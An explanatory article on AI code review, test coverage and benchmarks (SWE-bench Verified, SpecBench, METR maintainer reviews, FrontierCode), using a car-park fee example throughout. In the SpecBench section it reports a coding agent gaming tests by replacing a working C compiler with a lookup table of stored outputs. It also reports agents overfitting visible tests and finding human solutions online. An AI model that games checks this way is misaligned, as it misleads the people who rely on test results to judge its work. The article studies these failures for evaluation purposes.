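# AI code review and what passing tests can show about software quality

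## What tests and code review are meant to establish

In AI code review, an AI system reads a proposed change to a program and reports any faults it finds before the change is added. It works alongside automated testing, the older practice of running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Both checks matter more now that AI systems write much of the code that organisations release.

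A change usually starts with a task described in ordinary language, such as a bug report or a feature request. The task goes to a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps. The agent searches the project's files, edits them and runs the project's tests, often several times, until they pass. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase (all of the project's source code) that others can inspect line by line. A server runs the tests again. A reviewer, who may be a colleague or another AI system, comments on the change and either approves it or asks for revisions. Finally, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and decides which changes go in, merges the pull request, accepting it into the main version. If the reviewer is an AI system and the maintainer relies on its verdict, code can be merged without any person having read it.

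### External behaviour and internal quality

Running a test shows a program's external behaviour, meaning the outputs, errors and effects it produces for given inputs. Internal quality is how the code is built, especially how easily a programmer can understand, change and extend it without breaking something.

Internal quality has several parts, and each affects a later programmer's work in a different way. Clear names and layout make it quicker to work out what a function is for. Duplication matters because a programmer correcting a rule has to find every copy of it and can easily miss one. A function with many branches forces its reader to keep all of them in mind at once. Coupling, the degree to which parts of a program depend on each other's details, determines how far a small change spreads. Fit with the rest of the project matters too, because a change that adds new helper functions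 instead of using the existing ones leaves two versions to maintain.

Users can't see any of this on the day of release, but it shows when the program has to change, as large programs always do. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that a program's structure should anticipate later modifications, so that the regions a change affects are already well isolated and the edits aren't scattered throughout the text.

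A small example makes the difference concrete. A car park closes after six hours. It charges 4 for the first hour and 2 for each further hour, and it bills in whole hours. Here are two functions that compute the fee:

```python
def fee_table(hours):
    if hours == 1: return 4
    if hours == 2: return 6
    if hours == 3: return 8
    if hours == 4: return 10
    if hours == 5: return 12
    if hours == 6: return 14

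def fee_rule(hours):
    return 4 + 2 * (hours - 1)
```

Six tests, one for each possible stay, cover everything the car park allows. Both functions pass all six.

Now the owner decides to stay open round the clock and charge 3 for each further hour. In `fee_rule`, the programmer changes a 2 to a 3, and the line gives the right fee for any stay up to 24 hours. In `fee_table`, five of the six lines are now wrong and eighteen are missing, so she has to work out and type in 23 fees. A sensible programmer would replace the function with the rule, but `fee_table` doesn't state the rule, so she would first have to work it out from the numbers and check that the even steps were intended.

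### Tests sample the inputs

The car park is unusual in having only six inputs. Most functions accept far more than anybody could try, so a test suite is only a sample. Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of awkward cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

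The dictum holds for programs of ordinary size, but taken literally it is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online commentary on the dictum, points out that a programmer can prove a function correct if it has a finite set of inputs, by trying every one, as the six car-park tests do.

A clean test run is still evidence, and under ideal conditions it is possible to calculate how much. Let p be the probability that the program fails on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. One such test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failure would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that luck shrinks to one chance in twenty:

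(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. A program that fails once in every 400 uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 8% of the time, and a service that handles a million requests a day could fail on 3,000 of them without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million requires three million tests without a failure.

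Engineers have applied this reasoning to a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that offered to show its regulator that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand. A demand here is a set of sensor readings that calls for a safe shutdown. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.6, and the exact requirement is 4,603 demands without a failure. The plan called for 5,000 demands, supplied by a simulator.

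The calculation holds only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use and independent of one another, and if somebody can judge correctly whether each result is right. The parties to the reactor test agreed that the simulator's demands were representative and that they could judge each result correctly. Littlewood and Wright assume independence in their own analysis and call it an idealisation, though a reasonable one for demands that come far apart in time. In an ordinary test suite, programmers choose the cases by hand, such as a typical input, an empty list or a negative number. These cases may well expose more bugs per test than random ones would, but passing them does not establish a failure probability. A figure obtained in one setting would also not carry over to another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based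 Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

The formula also assumes a finished program that meets its tests once, whereas a coding agent edits and reruns until everything passes. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system repeatedly given fresh tests of 4,603 demands will eventually pass one, whatever its true failure rate and even without repairs. Their remedy is to base the length of the next test on when the software failed. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it must complete another 5,635 without fault after the repair; if it fails only on the 4,602nd, another 2,033 are enough. Passing one fixed suite after repeated runs is even weaker evidence, because the agent can fit its code to those particular cases, as `fee_table` does perfectly. Evaluators therefore distinguish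 visible tests, which the author of the code can see and run, from hidden tests, which they keep back for grading.

### Tests do not examine structure

Testing every possible input would fully establish a program's external behaviour but reveal nothing about its internal quality, because many different programs can behave the same way. The car-park functions passed an exhaustive test, but only one of them was fit to be extended, and more tests would not have shown which.

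Dijkstra made the same point about two programs, neither of them badly written. One checks a condition once and then enters one of two loops. The other has a single loop and checks the condition on every pass. He could prove that their outputs agree, but he could not regard them as equivalent in any other useful sense, and he came to see the choice between them as a real design decision.

He also thought structure mattered for correctness. If sampling can never establish that a large program is right, the remaining option is to read it and reason about it, which works only when the program is built so that a reader can follow the reasoning. This matters more as programs grow. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ, so a program with a hundred components that are each 99% likely to be right has about a 37%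 chance of being right. Anyone can check `fee_rule` against the price list for every stay at once in a few seconds, while the 24-hour version of `fee_table` would need 24 separate checks.

Some automated tools inspect structure by counting duplicated lines or branches. Researchers use such counts to track problems like structural erosion, in which a codebase's complexity becomes concentrated in functions that are already highly complex. Judging whether a design suits likely future changes is harder, and the reviewer normally does it.

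### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Much of the evidence about AI-written code comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks for comparing coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request filed with one of twelve open-source Python projects. The project has since resolved the issue by merging a pull request. The agent receives the issue text and the codebase from before the fix, but not the human solution or the grading tests. Its edits to the files form a patch.

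The grader then runs two groups of hidden tests:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check that the patch solves the problem.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch has not broken something unrelated.

A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both groups, and an agent's pass rate is the share of tasks it resolves. One task concerns a function in SymPy, an algebra library, that crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used a variable before giving it a value. The new test gives the function the same text and checks that it returns the right expression. A proper repair would pass this test, but so would a patch that treated this input as a special case.

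Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Three developers judged each task, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. Flaws remained, and OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

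Other features of the benchmark limit what a pass can show. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the grader runs only the test files added or changed with the human fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. The tasks are also small. The developers who screened them estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, which leaves little room for large design decisions.

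Nobody reads the patch during grading, so its structure affects the grade only when it happens to clash with the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on new models, tells the models not to change the tests. Its documentation, *SWE-bench Verified*, explains that a model might otherwise reorganise the code in a conceptually correct way, for example by renaming a method, and fail because the grading tests still use the old name.

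### Measuring a reviewer

Code review is supposed to cover what the tests leave out. A reviewer can object that the code behaves incorrectly in a case no test covers, or that it is correct but written in a way that will make later work harder. Defects are easier to count than design problems, and reviewers are usually measured by counting defects.

Suppose a 200-line pull request has ten defects, each on its own line, and researchers know all ten because they planted them. Reviewer A makes eight comments. Six identify real defects and two are false alarms. Recall is the share of the real defects that a reviewer finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that identify real defects, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Either number is easy to inflate on its own. A reviewer that flagged all 200 lines would have 100% recall but only 5% precision.

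F1 combines the two in a way that punishes this:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Reviewer A has an F1 score of 67%. The reviewer that flags every line scores under 10%, where a plain average of precision and recall would have given it more than 50%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a given team. In payment software, a missed defect can do far more harm than a false alarm. However, programmers who meet too many false alarms stop reading the comments.

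Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many defects a change contains. Recall is therefore always measured against a list of planted defects or of bugs discovered later. If a reviewer finds a real defect that is not on the list, the scoring counts it as a false alarm unless a person checks.

When a team uses more than one reviewer, it also needs to know their overlap, the number of real defects that both of them find. Let Reviewer B find five of the ten defects. The scores of A and B do not determine how well they do together:

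| Defects both reviewers find | Defects at least one finds | Defects both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

If the overlap is five, Reviewer B finds no defects that Reviewer A missed. If the two succeeded and failed independently, B would find half of A's six defects, just as it finds half of all ten, so the expected overlap would be three. An overlap consistently above three is a sign of correlated errors, meaning that the reviewers make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Ten defects are too few to show this, because chance alone would produce an overlap of four or five about a quarter of the time.

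## Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

Hidden tests can measure how far an agent's success on the visible tests extends to other inputs. EvalPlus (2023), an early example, added many more tests to each of the 164 short Python exercises in an existing benchmark. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole systems.

### How SpecBench measures the gap

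SpecBench has 30 tasks. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, and the largest is an operating-system kernel. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 to about 110,000 lines of code. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with the main functions left empty, and a set of visible tests. Each task has an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The reference solution passes all of them, so it is possible to pass both sets.

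The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may be a single query that does all three. The specification says that people will combine features like this, so the hidden tests are meant to add no new requirements.

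Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as a program's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the hidden ones. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. A gap of zero does not necessarily mean that a program works, since a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero, and some of the compilers in the study failed every test.

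The study included about 2,000 runs with three coding agents. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode used several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent for a new version of the code and selected which version to develop further.

Nearly all the models came close to full marks on the visible tests, so the hidden scores distinguished them much better. Models that do better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between the two scores on average, though even the strongest had some gap. But MMLU is only a rough guide. Claude Code, with one of the stronger models, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods the researchers tried.

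The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and the largest group has only eight tasks. One of these, the SQL database, has just 11 hidden tests, so each is worth nine points.

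Some of this gap would appear even if every agent worked honestly, because a test that needs several features at once is harder to pass. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 95% of the tests that use one feature but only about 81% (0.95⁴) of the tests that combine four, a gap of 14 percentage points. Larger programs have more features that can interact, so the same effect could explain part of the trend with size.

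### The compiler that looked up its answers

The most extreme result, which ordinary errors can't explain, came from a task to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. The task has 46 visible tests and 299 hidden ones. In one run, Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

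A later version in the same run looked up stored outputs instead of translating programs. Codex had compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an established C compiler, and stored what each one printed in a table of about 2,900 lines. Given a C program, the new "compiler" computed a short fingerprint of the text, looked it up in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Like `fee_table`, it relied on stored answers, but no table could hold every C program.

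The search program, AIDE, then selected the table over the genuine compiler because it ranked versions by their score on the visible tests. A team that accepted whichever version passed the largest number of those tests would have made the same choice.

### Gaming, overfitting and misreading

The lookup table is deliberate gaming, in the sense that its code has no use except to pass the tests. Zhao and colleagues found few such cases when they inspected representative programs by hand.

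They more often found code that had overfitted the tests through repeated repair. In the database task, agents tended to write separate pieces of code for joining, grouping and filtering, each good enough to pass its own tests. The pieces shared no record of which columns existed, so a query that grouped rows by a column from a joined table failed. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Further search did not reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps between visible and hidden results widened. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on speeding up code for graphics processors. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26 percentage points higher than the share that improved in realistic use. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points.

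An agent may also misread the specification. If no visible test covers the part it misread, its program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, just as an overfitted program does.

The gap is a single number, so it cannot distinguish these causes. Reading the code will expose a lookup table, and tracking the gap from step to step gives some evidence of overfitting across many runs. Misreading is the hardest to identify, because somebody would have to compare the agent's reasoning with the specification, and the researchers' classification of failures has no category for it. Their statement that any positive gap reflects gaming is therefore too strong, and they describe the database failures as unintentional.

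One of their experiments helps separate a lack of guidance from a lack of ability. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the SQL database the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could build the shared parts once it had tests that failed without them. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. In those cases the combinations were probably just hard to get right.

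Hidden tests may not be the best tool for catching deliberate gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes programming problems set up so that an agent could easily store the test answers or edit the test files. The paper compares hidden tests with a language model that judged the agent's work, and checks both against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

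### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

SpecBench supplies the tests, but in everyday work the agent often writes its own. The same misunderstanding can then affect both the program and its tests. Suppose the car park's owner counts a part-hour as a full hour, but the agent assumes that part-hours are free. The agent's function charges 4 for a 90-minute stay instead of 6. Its test also checks for 4, so the test passes and the wrong fee appears correct.

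Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes afterward. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python exercises. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and selected the least obvious fault for each task. The same model then wrote tests both in the conversation where it had produced the faulty code and in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

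Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught about 25%, and the description-based tests did better for all five models. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the program's lines they ran explained the difference. That share averaged more than 95% for every model under both conditions. The description-based tests caught more faults even though their inputs often triggered fewer. This suggests that the expected answers were wrong more often in tests written after the code, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly.

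The exercises were short, most of the models were small, and the researchers had picked faults that are hard to find, so neither percentage is a rate to expect in practice. Comparing them is more informative. A new conversation removes the influence of the faulty code, but the model can still misread the same description again.

A much larger study, *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026), shows how the text of agents' tests differs from that of people's tests. The researchers collected 204,673 test files from open-source projects, 24,941 by people and 179,732 by agents, and analysed them with a program without running the tests. They examined assertions, the lines that state what a test expects. An assertion is strong if it requires something specific, such as an exact value, and weak if it only checks, for instance, that a result exists. They also counted edge cases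 (inputs such as zero or an empty list) and calls that can make a test flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. The table compares the human files with an equally large random sample of the agent files.

| Measure | Human files | Agent files |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assertions | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Assertions of an unrecognised type | 1.5% | 11.6% |
| Kinds of edge case per file | 0.32 | 0.62 |
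| Calls that risk flakiness, per file | 0.30 | 0.41 |

These figures are weak evidence that agents try a wider range of awkward inputs and write somewhat less dependable tests. The analysis recognised assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agent files, largely because it could not read the plain `assert` statements that many Python programmers use. Jhanglani and colleagues concede that this invalidates a direct comparison of assertion strength. They also report that neither group tested negative numbers, but this is probably a fault in their tool, which searched for a single constant, whereas Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1.

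Even a perfect version of this analysis would miss a shared misunderstanding. The mistaken car-park test accepts only 4, so the analysis would count it as strong.

Tests written before the agent touched the code are less exposed to this problem, and agents seem to leave them unchanged more often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 114,134 merged Java pull requests from 391 projects, finds that pull requests involving agents added more tests but changed and deleted fewer existing ones. It remains unclear whether the quality of the tests differed. Old tests still need updating when requirements change, and the study advises teams not to assume that an agent will do it.

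It is also unclear how much agents gain from writing tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 wrote almost no new tests while fixing software issues, yet performed about as well as the top-ranking agents. Models differ in many other ways, so this alone does not show that the tests are useless.

### Tests that reject correct programs

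Tests can also reject correct code, and OpenAI found that this happened often enough on SWE-bench Verified to distort the results. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description did not require. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single problem with a function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

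OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, while the hidden tests required two.

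Some of the faults instead made the tests too lenient, which can raise a score rather than lower it. Low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, was the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks according to the engineers and in 4.1% according to the agent review. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

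### What hidden tests leave open

Hidden tests prevent an agent from succeeding by storing the answers to particular tests, as long as the tests and their solutions are actually hidden. On SWE-bench Verified, they often were not hidden. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, presumably because the public code was in its training data. One task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled the name from Django's release notes. Hidden tests also lose their value if a team generates many versions of a program and keeps the one with the best hidden score, because the team is then selecting for those tests.

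A hidden set can also omit a whole kind of behaviour. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers tested it against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs, and it passes them all. Zhao and colleagues found that it passed 97.8% of the visible tests in SpecBench's compiler task but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passed three values to a function defined for two. The torture suite checks that valid programs give the right output, so adding more tests of that type would not have exposed the fault.

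The database programs failed hidden tests in SpecBench because their poor structure led to wrong answers. Poorly structured code that still gives right answers, as in `fee_table`, passes hidden tests as well as visible ones, and maintainers have rejected patches that passed both.

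## Maintainers judging patches that had passed the tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers to review AI-written patches to their own projects (METR, 2026). Most of the patches had already passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. Two of the reviewers maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The other two maintain Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests for Python programs.

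### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

The 296 AI patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The grader had passed 265 of them. The other 31 appear to be failing patches that the maintainers read as a check on the grader. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches, which were a random half of the original fixes for the same issues and had all been merged by the projects at the time.

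The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code often has recognisable patterns and a maintainer may remember a fix to her own project. If they recognised old fixes and approved them with less scrutiny, the comparison would be slightly biased against the AI patches.

Maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. They either accepted the patch or asked for changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far along the patch was towards being mergeable. They worked without continuous integration, the server that normally runs the tests and style checks on every pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, but it is hard to know whether the lack of continuous integration made them stricter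 or more lenient. METR also deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests, both of which favoured the agents.

### The size of the gap

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged every one. Some of these refusals may be well founded, for instance if a project's standards have risen, but others probably reflect differences of taste. Either way, 100% would be the wrong yardstick for the AI patches. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

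adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores stay the same because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the raw merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, and the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below it, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. Let g be the grader's pass rate and m the raw merge rate, both in per cent:

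g − m = 34.9

g − m/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives m/0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 23 and g is about 58. The agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and the maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23% of the issues, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment. The figure calculated from these averages is slightly lower, at a little over 40%.

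The standard error doesn't account for the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 29 points, so its size is less certain, but it does not disappear.

METR also tried a more forgiving standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The agents' scores were still roughly half their scores from the grader, so maintainers' quibbles over the last details do not fully explain the gap.

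METR may also have introduced an error by assuming that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, because OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct code. In METR's check of failing patches, the maintainers accepted a patch for only one of 27 issues, but METR had not picked those patches at random. The comparison of 39% with 68% does not depend on this assumption, because it includes only patches that passed.

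A fairer objection is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work before it is merged. METR accepts this and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The objection matters a good deal for estimating how useful agents are, but less for judging what a passing result shows, because the maintainers reviewed the same code that had passed the tests.

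### Why they rejected passing patches

The maintainers sorted most of their rejections into three categories. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not resolve the issue or contained bugs. "Breaks other code" meant it damaged something elsewhere in the project. "Code quality" covered problems such as verbose code or ignoring the project's standards.

A patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks a neighbouring feature has the wrong external behaviour, which a better test could have caught. Such cases are expected when the grader runs only the test files that the human fix touched. They are further evidence that test suites sample too few inputs, but they are not evidence about how the code is built.

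Only the code-quality rejections support the claim that correct behaviour can hide poor internal quality, and these vary in seriousness. Some patches duplicate an existing helper function, which makes later work harder, while others have house-style violations that a formatting tool can often fix in a second. A maintainer who rejects a patch for its quality is also predicting how it would affect later work, and only the code's history after merging could confirm that prediction.

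The 24-point gap overstates how often the maintainers objected to quality alone. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. But METR recorded only one main reason for each rejection, so a patch that was both wrong and clumsily written may be counted only under core functionality.

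The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus had 60 passing patches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 51, but the maintainers accepted only slightly more of its patches. On many of the issues where it improved, its patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality.

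The clearest evidence that passing tests can hide differences in code quality comes from GPT-5. It had 61 passing patches in the sample and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 63, so their test results were nearly the same. The maintainers did see a difference, and METR describes GPT-5 as substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The changes were also very small, with the human fixes in the sample altering about 17 lines on average. That leaves little room for bad design, and larger changes might well produce more objections to structure.

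### Whether the gap is growing

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' scores by release date and found that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate. This is weak evidence of a growing gap, because the standard error is 5.5 and the 95% range, about −1 to 20, includes zero. When METR excluded GPT-5, to keep only models that had led the field at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1. The trend also varied by project. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest, but appeared to narrow by 12 for scikit-learn.

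Even if the gap really were widening, that would not mean passing patches had become worse. Suppose that, after the adjustment, maintainers always reject 42% of passing patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the issues, so the gap would be 13 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released about fifteen months later, passed on about 66%, so the gap would be 28 points. The gap would have doubled with no change in the quality of a typical passing patch.

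Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It looked only at the merge rates and compared a rising line with a flat one. The author fitted each line to all the models but one, predicted the merge rate of the model left out, and repeated this for each model. The flat line predicted better, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for the rising line.

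Five models are too few to support that conclusion. The two errors correspond to typical misses of 10 and 11.4 percentage points, a small difference. Fitting a rising line also requires estimating two quantities from only four points, so one unusual model can throw it off badly, and a flat line may predict better even when the true trend is upward. The sequence mixes models of different sizes from two companies. The merge rate also doesn't capture the kind of progress METR saw in Claude 4 Opus, whose patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

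METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5's horizons were 39 minutes and 2 minutes, respectively. These are rough estimates, because the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate.

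Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in September 2025, was the newest model in the study. Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects such shortfalls to close quickly. According to The Decoder, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would not last long. At that pace, closing it would take ten to twenty months. His argument assumes that the ability to write mergeable code grows as fast as other abilities, and METR's merge data are too noisy to confirm that.

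### A smaller study of harder tasks

An earlier comparison used much larger changes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) took 18 issues from two mature open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average and had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that came with the human fix. METR excluded several runs because the agent had found the human solution online.

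The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests, each for a different issue, and judged none of them ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem found | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
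| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other code-quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

The problems outside the core function were about as common in pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed. If that pattern held in a larger sample, a passing result would give almost no information about the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken.

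One of the passing pull requests added a function that extracts part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them, so a family emoji built from several codes counts as one. It passed a thorough set of tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent's code was longer, contained redundant checks and reimplemented the counting, which the library already had a function for. As in `fee_table`, the code behaved correctly but was poorly structured by comparison, though the fault here was much milder.

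Another passing pull request was for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. Unlike the human version, this one skipped missing items and returned the list at the end. The tests did not cover either difference, and the instructions did not specify which behaviour was right.

The 2025 study's "none of 15" and the later study's 39% do not establish that larger changes are much worse. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so the comparable figure is none of four. If every passing patch had a 39% chance of acceptance, all four would still be rejected about 14% of the time. The standards also differed, because the 2025 reviewers marked the agent down for missing tests, while the maintainers in the later study ignored missing tests. The 2025 reviewers were METR staff, not maintainers, and they had no re-reviewed human patches to show how strict they were.

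### FrontierCode and the models of 2026

The nearest equivalent for newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers write down in advance what they would require of a patch. A combination of tests, scripts and language models then applies those criteria to the agents' patches, which the maintainers do not read.

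Some of the criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. For example, a patch that meets every blocker but misses criteria worth a fifth of the total weight scores 80%.

The checks go well beyond ordinary hidden tests. One limits which files a patch may change and by how much. Another runs the agent's own tests on the old code and requires them to fail, which shows that they respond to the change. An incorrect test can still meet this requirement, since a test that expects the wrong parking fee would also fail on code that calculated no fee. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct patch isn't rejected for using different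 names.

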